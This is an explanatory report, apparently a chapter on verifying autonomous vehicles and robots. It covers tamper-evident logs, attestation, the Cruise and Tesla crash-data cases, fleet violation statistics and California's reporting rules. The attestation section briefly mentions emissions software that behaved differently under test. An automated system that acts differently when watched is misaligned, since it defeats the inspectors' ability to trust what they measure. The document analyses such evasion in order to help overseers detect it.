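The original code for 8:40:10 is 370, the last three digits of 758 × 7 + 64 = 5,370. An inspector who recalculates it from the altered speed gets 365 and knows that something is wrong. If the forger also replaces 370 with 365, the code for 8:40:20 no longer matches. Deleting the 8:40:10 entry would break the chain too, because the final code would become 361.

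A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every code after the change. The new chain is consistent and ends in 610, so the inspector can detect the forgery only if someone outside the company already has the original final code, 645. For example, the robot could send its latest code to the city every hour, which would leave a forger less than an hour to make the change. Cutting entries off the end of the log also leaves a consistent chain, but the city's copy would reveal the cut.

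The toy formula is easy to cheat because speeds of 5.8, 5.9 and 9.0 km/h also end in 645. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody is known to have found two files with the same code.

### Which machine made the record?

Digital signatures can show which robot a log came from, which a hash chain cannot do. A robot can carry a protected chip containing a secret number, called a private key, that never leaves the chip. The chip uses this key to sign each entry, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger with access to the operator's servers could recalculate all the hashes but could not produce the chip's signatures. To rely on the signatures, the city needs a trustworthy list of which public key belongs to which robot.

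The chip can also number its signatures with a counter that only goes up. If the log jumps from signature 4,107 to 4,109, an entry is missing.

However, the chip signs whatever the robot's computer sends it. If the software reports 5.8 km/h when the wheels are turning at 6.4, the false entry will have a valid signature. So the inspector also needs to know which software was running.

Remote attestation provides evidence of which software a robot is running. As the robot starts up, each program calculates a hash of the next one before running it, and a chip stores the hashes so that nobody can rewrite them until the next restart. The inspector's computer sends the robot a random number. The chip signs this number together with the stored hashes, and the inspector compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. Because the random number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an answer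 from when the robot was running approved software. To find out what was running at 8:40 on Tuesday, the city would need an answer it requested that day, after the robot's last restart before 8:40.

Attestation shows what the robot loaded at start-up. An attacker may have altered a program since then. Attestation also misses changes to maps and speed settings, which can affect the robot's behaviour, unless the robot hashes those files too. Approved software can also be deceptive, like the emissions software that behaved differently under test.

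Remote computing makes attestation harder. Ali and colleagues describe machines that share planning, learning and even fallback decisions with distant servers, so their overseers must also trust the cloud provider and the stores of trained models. If a server planned the route down Mill Street, a check of the robot's own computer would miss the software that planned it.

### Software numbers and safety checksums

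UN Regulation 156, on software updates for vehicles, uses a simpler method. The maker gives an identification number to the software relevant to a particular type approval, and must change the number when a software change requires a new or extended approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval documents. If the car does not store the number, the maker must tell the approval authority which software versions belong to the approval.

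This number helps an inspector find a car whose software does not match its approval, but it is a label and not a measurement of the software. The regulation requires makers to protect the number against unauthorised changes. If someone altered the software and left the number alone, an inspector would not detect the change by reading the number. Two cars with the same number may also run different software, because an update that does not affect the approval can leave the number unchanged.

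Many industrial robots display a safety checksum, a short code calculated from settings such as the maximum speed and the areas the arm must not enter. The person who sets up the robot tests the settings and writes down the code. If a technician later raises the arm's speed limit from 1.0 m/s to 1.5 m/s, the code changes, and an inspector can see that it no longer matches the written one without going through every setting.

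The old code returns if the technician restores the old limit before the inspection. A four-character code like this one has only 65,536 possible values, enough to catch nearly all accidental changes but too few to stop a determined forger. The checksum also covers only the settings, so it stays the same if someone moves the laser scanner so far that it no longer scans the doorway.

None of these methods can show that a sensor reading was right. The robot with oversized wheels from the first section would produce a correctly chained and signed log of speeds that were all too low. The methods also cannot show that the robot logged every event. If a near miss does not trigger the recorder, the robot creates no entry, so there is no break in the chain or gap in the counter.

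### Committing to a record without revealing it

An operator may refuse to hand over complete records because they contain trade secrets or private information. It can instead commit to a record by giving the authority a hash of it now and revealing the record itself later if asked. The hash alone reveals nothing useful, but it prevents the operator from changing the record unnoticed.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using commitments to enforce a limit on weapons. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who campaign for such limits. The treaty they considered would ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own but allow weapons that people control remotely. A remotely controlled weapon might need only new software to become autonomous. They thought it virtually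 impossible to verify that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option, and expected states to find such a search far too intrusive. They therefore proposed checking, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it.

For each attack, the state would keep a secret record containing the video and data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. A "glass box" attached to the console, so called because its hardware and software would be public, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes during periodic visits, and anyone who stole the organisation's database would get "only strings of gibberish".

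Another glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired and receive the hash from the console. If the weapon fired at 14:03:07 and the console issued the command at 14:03:09, the command can't have caused the shot. If investigators had good grounds to suspect an illegal attack, they would ask the state for its record and check it against the hash.

This would make it very hard to invent a record after an attack. It would do less to stop a state from staging one during the attack by having an operator press the button whenever the software recommends it. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they call the design a conceptual sketch. Because a secret weapon would have no glass box, they also rely on inspections and national intelligence. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that the combination should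 be enough to deter cheating.

The same method would help on Mill Street, where the city had to trust the operator to select the right readings. Each robot could send the city a hash of each minute of its log. When a parent complained about 8:40, the city could ask for the records from 8:35 to 8:45 and check each one against its hash, without learning where the robot went the rest of the day. If the operator claimed to have no record for 8:41, the hash for that minute would prove that one had existed.

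A short record needs extra protection because the city could work out its contents from its hash. If the record contained a single speed between 0 and 10 km/h, to one decimal place, the city could hash all 101 possible records and see which one matched. To prevent this, the robot adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and the operator reveals that number along with the record.

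### Cruise: a video that regulators disputed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). An intact log would have preserved that classification even though it was wrong.

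The robotaxi's cameras recorded the dragging. The dispute was about what Cruise showed and told the authorities. The most detailed account comes from a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024).

Cruise's first video ended before the car dragged the pedestrian and was only 14 seconds long. A 45-second version from nine cameras showed the dragging. It became available at 2:14 the next morning, but the company's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Senior staff were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. Cruise planned to play the full video in the meetings and let it "speak for itself".

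At the meeting with NHTSA, the video did not play to the end. Someone remarked that a car should never be moved while a person is trapped under it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the robotaxi had done that. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. At 2:37 it submitted a written report that left out the dragging, although NHTSA's instructions asked for details of what happened after a crash. A paralegal had drafted the report without knowing about the dragging, and the lawyers who reviewed it did not add it. Cruise left it out of the ten-day report too, and wrote that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in the 30-day report, after its owner, General Motors (GM), urged it to.

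California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also met Cruise on 3 October. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting said a colleague had played the full version, though with connection problems, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined the colleague's computer and confirmed that it held the 45-second file and that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes. They did not confirm which video he had played or whether it had reached the end.

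The DMV then asked for a longer video from all nine cameras. On 13 October Cruise showed officials a video from six cameras, leaving out the low front views that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. When the officials objected, Cruise uploaded the full 45-second video that day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers, citing both the danger of the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the dragging.

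Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video for the DMV. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. It noted in Cruise's favour that San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments had seen the whole video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with the company. But one employee recalled hearing that a colleague who had met the DMV felt "lucky they didn't ask" about the car's movement.

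The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The report is valuable for its timeline and documents, but less reliable as a judgment of the company's motives.

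The federal settlements were harsher. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, and in November the company agreed to pay another $500,000 (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian*, 2024). Along with the September fine, Cruise had to submit a plan for improving its crash reporting, according to CarPro, a car-buying site. In November it admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The $500,000 payment was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors put a criminal case on hold while the company meets certain conditions. The agreement lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024) and requires annual reports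 and a safety compliance programme (RetailWire, *GM's Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report*, 2024).

Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, which never resumed.

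Hashes and signatures would have made little difference here, because nobody accused Cruise of altering the recording. If the company had uploaded the full file to the DMV on 3 October, nobody would have needed to examine a laptop to find out what officials had seen. But the file alone would not have been enough. NHTSA already had the video when it received the first false report, and a regulator that handles many crashes needs a written account that points out the important facts.

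### Benavides v. Tesla: data the maker could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

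Within about three minutes, the car had packed its camera and sensor data into one file, a "collision snapshot", and sent it to Tesla, according to a chronology of the trial evidence by Electrek, an electric vehicle news site. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did.

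Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued, and from May 2023 they asked Tesla for the data. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and some logs, but not the snapshot. It searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. When neither search found the snapshot, Tesla concluded that the car had never sent it. Tesla told the court in May 2024 that it had no more data.

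In August 2024, more than five years after the crash, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected that the computer might install updates and destroy the evidence. A deleted file usually stays in a computer's memory only until new data overwrites it. The hacker instead worked from a copy of the memory and within minutes found the crash data and proof that Tesla had received it.

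The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data, and asked the judge to rule against it without a trial on the main issue. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) denied that request. Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had possessed the data all along and had been negligent in failing to find it, but she saw too little evidence that the company had withheld it deliberately. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering and analysing the data. Electrek reports that a judge in a separate Florida case called Tesla's claim that it could not locate certain test reports "not credible" and said it appeared to be a wilful misrepresentation.

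The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) ahead. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The data did not settle who was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla's lawyer argued that a driver watching the road would have had time to react.

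In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also asked the court to overturn the verdict. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

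The plaintiffs recovered the file because the police had kept the wreck's computers and nothing had overwritten the memory. A more dependable safeguard would be for a car uploading crash data to also send a receipt with the file's name, time and hash to a regulator or another outside body. Tesla could not then have concluded that the file had never existed, and a court would not have had to decide whether to believe Tesla's account of its search. The hash would also make it possible to detect whether a company had altered its only copy. The Cruise and Tesla cases do not show how often companies do this, because both came to light through recordings that survived.

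Stronger security could make independent checks harder. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and the same recovery would not work on a car that crashed today. Encryption and locked chips protect a record from forgery, but if the maker holds the only key, they also prevent the police and the injured person's experts from reading it. A rule that requires a tamper-proof recorder also has to specify who besides the maker can read its data.

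## How can compliance be judged across a whole fleet?

A trustworthy log can show whether one robot was speeding at 8:40 on Tuesday. Before renewing the operator's permit, the city also needs to know how often the fleet of 400 robots breaks the rules. The city can calculate that rate from a count of violations and a measure of exposure, meaning the miles, hours or encounters in which a violation could have occurred.

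### Why does exposure matter?

Suppose operator A's robots entered Mill Street 12 times during closed hours last year, and operator B's robots did so 3 times. A's robots reached the street while it was closed 120,000 times, and B's did so 6,000 times. A's robots therefore broke the rule in one encounter out of 10,000 and B's in one out of 2,000. B's robots were five times as likely to drive in, even though A's had more violations in total.

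Crash figures often leave out how much the vehicles drove. According to the California State Assembly, companies have reported 1,352 self-driving vehicle crashes in California to the federal government since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These figures can't show which state's robotaxis are safest, because they don't include the miles driven in each state.

The best measure of exposure depends on the harm. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 and that nearly half of its miles now carry no passenger. Dividing passenger injuries by total miles would make riding look almost twice as safe as it is. Empty miles should count in full for pedestrian injuries, since an empty car can still hit someone. An inspector interested in speeding near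 schools needs to know how often the cars drove past a school.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose the city will tolerate one violation in 10,000 encounters, and a new operator's robots have had 5,000 encounters without a violation. This is weak evidence that the robots meet the limit, because a fleet that averages one violation in 10,000 encounters would have a clean record after 5,000 about 61% of the time.

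If each encounter has the same probability p of a violation, and the encounters are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After 5,000 encounters without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the robots' violation rate is 6 in 10,000, which is too high for the city. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the robots need a total of about 30,000 encounters without a violation. At 100 encounters each school day, that takes 300 school days, or more than a year and a half of school.

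The bound means that a fleet with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce such a clean record only one time in twenty. The robots may still sometimes break the rule.

The same arithmetic shows that a short road test can prove little. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the maker of an ordinary self-driving car to test it for at least 50,000 miles before offering it to the public. If the car has no crashes in that distance, the upper bound on its crash rate is one per 16,700 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so the test can't show that the car is as safe as they are. The test can still expose obvious problems, and the DMV also reviews a description of the maker's safety case.

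### What if some violations go unnoticed?

If the city's software detects a share d of violations, the upper bound on the true rate becomes 3/(d × n). With a detector that misses half, the city needs 60,000 clean encounters instead of 30,000. It needs still more if it finds any violations:

| Violations found | Encounters needed if the detector catches all | Encounters needed if it misses half |
|---|---|---|
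| 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 94,900 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 125,900 |

(Each figure is for showing, at the 95% level, that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.)

The city has to measure d. It could have the operator drive a robot into the closed street 100 times, at moments the inspector picks, and count the alerts. If 50 alerts arrive, the detector probably catches between 40% and 60% of such violations.

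This correction assumes that the detector misses violations at random. If its map lacks the northern entrance to Mill Street, it will miss every robot that enters from there, and more encounters would not reveal the problem.

### Why sort the evidence by software version?

The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, but robots running the same software have the same software faults. In the earlier example, software that ignored the switch to summer time would have passed any number of tests in February. Even in ordinary conditions, ten robots that follow the same map past the same roadworks may all succeed or all fail. If every group of ten behaves alike, 30,000 encounters provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1 in 1,000.

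A shared fault can also be too rare to appear in most testing. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly cites an account that traces the shutdown to a tiny rounding error, which the software could misread as the car being in the wrong place. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles.

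A fault found in one city is evidence about every car that runs the same software. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

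Combining versions can hide a bad one. Suppose the operator of the delivery robots has recently begun to replace version 8 of its software with version 9:

| Software version | Encounters | Violations | Violations per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 100,000 | 8 | 0.8 |

The fleet as a whole appears to meet the city's limit of 1 in 10,000, but the new version breaks the rule eight times as often as the limit allows. The fleet's average will get worse as more robots receive the update.

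When an update changes how robots respond to closed streets, the count of clean encounters has to start again. An operator that records 100 encounters a day and makes such a change every 30 school days would collect only 3,000 encounters per version. From that count, it could never show a violation rate below 1 in 1,000, even if every encounter were clean.

Earlier evidence should still count after some updates. A new lid for the delivery box probably doesn't affect where the robot drives. A change to the route planner may not matter either, if a separate safety controller enforces the closure. The operator should have to show that an update doesn't affect compliance, because software often has connections that its developers overlook.

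### Why did California drop disengagement reports?

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements" every year. These were occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The last annual release, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), covers the year to November 2025 and says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

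Comparing companies by their reported disengagements would reward the wrong behaviour. If one company tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and another tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, the second will report fewer disengagements and run more risk. A company could also lower its count by testing on easy roads. The reports also did not cover vehicles in public service under a deployment permit, so they left out the stage when a service reached the most people.

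Manufacturers opposed expanding these reports. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, they argued that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures all describe essentially the same event, a car reaching a minimal risk condition. The DMV agreed to drop disengagements. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that many disengagements happened for routine reasons and gave little insight into safety.

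The manufacturers were right about routine takeovers, but the three events differ. Suppose a test car with every part working begins to turn across a cyclist's path, and the safety driver grabs the wheel. The old rule covered this takeover, but the new rule requires a report only if the company considers the misjudgment a system failure. A better rule might have required companies to report takeovers that prevented a crash or a traffic violation, which they can estimate by simulating what the car would have done next.

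### What do companies report now?

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what each kind of permit holder owes:

| Report | During testing | In public service |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, if a safety driver is on board | Quarterly, if the car needs a person ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, if driverless |
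| Miles travelled | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required |
| Collisions | Within days for some crashes, monthly for others | Same as in testing |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due on 30 September. By early December, a robotaxi service had therefore been required to file only one quarterly report, and one quarter is too short to show a trend.

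An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024), would have made companies report similar data (miles, immobilisations and traffic citations) every quarter, but the governor vetoed it. Robotaxi companies report separately to the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules don't change its requirements, according to Inside Global Tech.

### System failures

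A company must report a system failure when a malfunction keeps the automated driving system from driving reliably and a person takes over in response. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the permit type, date, time, latitude, longitude and cause. The company picks from nine causes: software, hardware, other road users, weather, road surface or traffic, construction, lost communication, other emergencies and collisions. It should also describe the cause in words a non-technical person can understand.

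These reports could show that a fleet's failures cluster in rain or at construction sites. Coordinates to four decimal places locate each failure to within about ten metres, which is precise enough to identify the junction but not always the lane.

The company decides whether a takeover was a response to a failure or a precaution, so it can easily lower its count. It could also tell safety drivers to take over at the first sign of difficulty, before any failure becomes obvious. The form has no column for the vehicle's identification number, so the DMV can't tell from the form alone whether ten failures came from ten cars or from one faulty car.

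### Immobilisations

Before these reports began, the DMV knew of immobilisations only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) is more detailed than the form for system failures. For each immobilized car, the company reports the date, time, place, vehicle number and speed limit. It also reports how many minutes passed before a person drove the car, what the company tried first, and how it finally removed the car. Numbered codes show whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, stopped on rail tracks, or interfered with an active emergency, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other. An inspector could use this data to find out whether a company is getting faster at clearing its cars, or whether they keep getting stuck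 at the same junction.

A stop counts as an immobilisation only if the car is in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it, so the reports leave out some long stops. For example, a robotaxi that holds up traffic for fifteen minutes at a dark traffic signal and then drives on by itself is not counted. This omission matters for events like the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, after which Waymo's stopped cars completed their trips.

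The rules are less clear about a car that starts moving again after a remote assistant instructs it. The definition seems to exclude this case because nobody drove or retrieved the car, yet the form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways to remove a car. Two companies could therefore interpret the rules differently and report very different totals for the same behaviour. A company could also report fewer cases by having its cars pull into a parking bay before they stop, although that would usually be good for other road users.

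### Hard braking

Companies must report any braking in autonomous mode that slows the car by at least 3 m/s and exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. On such a road, braking at 6 m/s² for half a second just qualifies, because it slows the car by exactly 3 m/s.

Sudden braking matters because the car behind may not stop in time. In research cited by the California State Assembly, 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

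The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* (2025) has columns for the time, place and vehicle, the object that triggered the braking, the distance to it, the closing speed, the total reduction in speed and the hardest braking. The DMV can use the distance and closing speed to calculate the time to collision and identify some near misses. If a company often enters "no recognized object", its cars may be braking for things that aren't there. But the entry records what the software perceived, so the form would list a vehicle if the software mistook a shadow for a van.

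A report of hard braking doesn't show whether the car braked to avoid hitting a child or frightened the driver behind for no reason. The DMV had planned to ask permit applicants for all the factors that contributed to each event, but dropped this after companies said that reviewing events by hand would take too much work. It can still ask about particular incidents. The DMV also narrowed the definition of hard braking after companies warned that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. The 35 mph threshold excludes many residential streets and school zones, where pedestrians are most likely to step into the road.

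The reports also omit near misses in which the car swerved or failed to brake. A company could avoid reports by limiting its cars' braking to 4.9 m/s², but this would be dangerous. From 20 m/s, a car braking at 4.9 m/s² needs about 41 metres to stop, compared with 25 metres at 8 m/s².

The requirement applies only to testing, which is its largest gap. Once a fleet is in public service, its hard braking no longer appears in these reports. Companies drove about 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

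### Miles and collisions

Companies report how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode on public roads. The DMV can use these totals to calculate immobilisations or collisions per million miles.

Total miles are the wrong denominator for a hard-braking rate because the rate then depends on where the cars drive. Suppose a company tests for 100,000 miles, 80,000 of them on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, and reports 40 hard-braking events, all on those roads. If it moves half of those 80,000 miles to slower streets, it should report about 20 events, and its rate per mile will halve even though its cars drive the same way as before. To prevent this, companies would have to report their miles separately by speed limit.

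Collision reports follow the federal format, discussed below. The maker must also keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision for three years, so the DMV can check the company's description against a recording. Mileage and collision reports don't reveal violations that cause no crash. California can now learn of some of these through notices from police officers, but only if an officer sees the violation.

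The forms for braking, immobilisations and system failures have no column for the software version. The DMV can request the version when it asks about an incident, but it can't routinely compare one version with the next. Adding the column would take little work, since a company should know which version its cars are running. Companies would also need to report miles by version, because the DMV can't compare failure counts fairly without knowing how far each version has driven.

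Reports on privately owned cars contain even less. For immobilisations and system failures, the maker may leave out the date, time, place and vehicle number. This protects owners' privacy, but if 40 private cars got stuck in one quarter, the DMV could not tell whether they were all at the same junction on the same evening.

### Federal crash reports

Under the June 2025 version of NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report a crash only if the driving system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days to report the most serious crashes. For automated driving systems, they must also report each month any less serious crashes that cause property damage above a threshold. California has copied this version into its own rules and will keep applying it within the state if the federal government withdraws it.

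Crashes are harder to conceal than hard braking, because a crash may involve another driver, a police report or an insurance claim. The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes that companies reported over 12 months. But the data collected under the federal order do not include miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

The order covers both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, but the reporting threshold is higher for driver assistance. A company has to report a crash involving driver assistance only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

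### The crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed

A company can report only the crashes it learns about. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found gaps in the telemetry Tesla used to learn of crashes. A car needed a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send its data. Tesla also mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deployed, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

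Suppose a company's cars have 100 police-reported crashes, but its telemetry registers only the 18 in which an airbag deployed. If the company compares those 18 with the national rate of police-reported crashes, its cars will seem more than five times as safe as average, even if they crash just as often as the average car. The missing crashes also aren't a random sample. Hitting a pedestrian often doesn't set off an airbag, so the telemetry could miss some of the crashes that matter most.

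The federal rules have since become narrower. Until June 2025, companies had to report a crash with driver assistance if a vehicle needed towing, even if no one was hurt and no airbag deployed. That requirement has ended, so the public now gets less information about the kind of crash that Tesla's telemetry was likely to miss. In August 2025, NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

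California's new reports cover automated driving systems but not driver assistance, so they do not fill this gap. CBT News reports that Tesla has not moved past the earliest stage of the state's permit process for driverless cars. Tesla also objected that the state's proposed requirements for reporting crashes and system failures were burdensome.

### China's live upload

Since 2017, China has required new electric and plug-in hybrid cars to send data while driving, including their position, speed, distance travelled and battery condition. The data goes to the cars' makers, which pass it on to government platforms. Under the 2016 version of the technical standard, GB/T 32960, a car sends data at least every 30 seconds, with readings every second around a serious fault. The system is mainly used to monitor battery safety and prevent subsidy fraud, but it shows what an authority could learn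 from a continuous feed.

Readings sent every 30 seconds will often miss an individual speeding car. A car travelling at 50 km/h crosses a 200-metre school zone in 14.4 seconds, so it has only a 48% chance of sending a reading from inside the zone. These gaps matter much less when judging a whole fleet. If cars sped through the zone 10,000 times, about 4,800 of those trips would produce a reading, and the authority could estimate the true number because it knows how often the cars report. The same feed also includes lawful trips, so the authority can compare the number of violations with the total amount of driving.

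| | California's reports | US federal crash reports | China's live upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers ordinary driving | Total miles only | No | Yes, at intervals |
| Allows a rate per mile | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| Shows whether software was driving | Yes | Yes | Not in the 2016 standard |
| Who picks out the events | The company | The company | The authority |

The authority benefits from being able to pick out events itself, because it can test a new rule on old data without asking companies to find the violations. But the data passes through the maker's servers, so the maker could still alter or withhold it. The authority also receives a record of where millions of private drivers go, which is a large loss of privacy just to check speed limits.

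A city could get much of the benefit of checking every record by checking a random sample. If each delivery robot sends the city a hash of every minute of its log, as in the previous section, the city can later pick 3,000 of those minutes at random and ask for their records. Because the city picks the minutes, the operator can't offer only its best records. If none of the 3,000 minutes shows speeding, the robots probably sped in fewer than one minute in 1,000. The city will have seen only a tiny part of where the robots went.

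## How can an authority change the limits of machines already in use?

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across a large part of the city. Waymo's robotaxis made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

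The city could see the stopped cars without telemetry, but it had no dependable way to make the fleet do something different. An authority has four main ways to change what machines in use may do. It can phone the operator, send the fleet a boundary on a digital map, restrict the company's permit so that the company has to change its software, or use a recall, which may be an over-the-air update. A phone call can move one car within minutes, while a recall can change every car but may take weeks.

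### A phone call to the operator

A phone call works well when one car is in the way. The dispatcher describes where it is, and someone at the company looks through the car's cameras and gets it moving.

Calls work badly when many cars need help at once. Even if each of the 31 calls had freed a car, they would have resolved only about 2% of the stops. If 100 cars are stuck, each needs three minutes of a remote worker's time, and five workers are on duty, the last car will wait about an hour. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The blackout produced so many of these requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

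*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, describes about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but the State Assembly's figure counts stops, and one car may have stopped at several junctions. The difference affects the remedy. If 300 cars each stopped five times, the software probably needed to handle dark signals better, while if 1,500 cars each got stuck once, the company may also have needed more staff. Waymo has since updated its cars to recognize blackouts better.

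Since 1 July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has required self-driving car companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. According to the text published by FindLaw, a legal information site, a remote operator must answer within 30 seconds and know the situation of the company's cars. The operator must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each car must also have a voice link so that a firefighter standing next to it can reach the operator just as quickly.

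The 30-second limit deals with the 53-minute hold, but it covers only how long a company takes to answer. The company could pick up in 20 seconds and then need 20 minutes to move the car. In August 2025, a driverless car got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to Cortese's office. Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies had no duty to send anyone to help at the scene.

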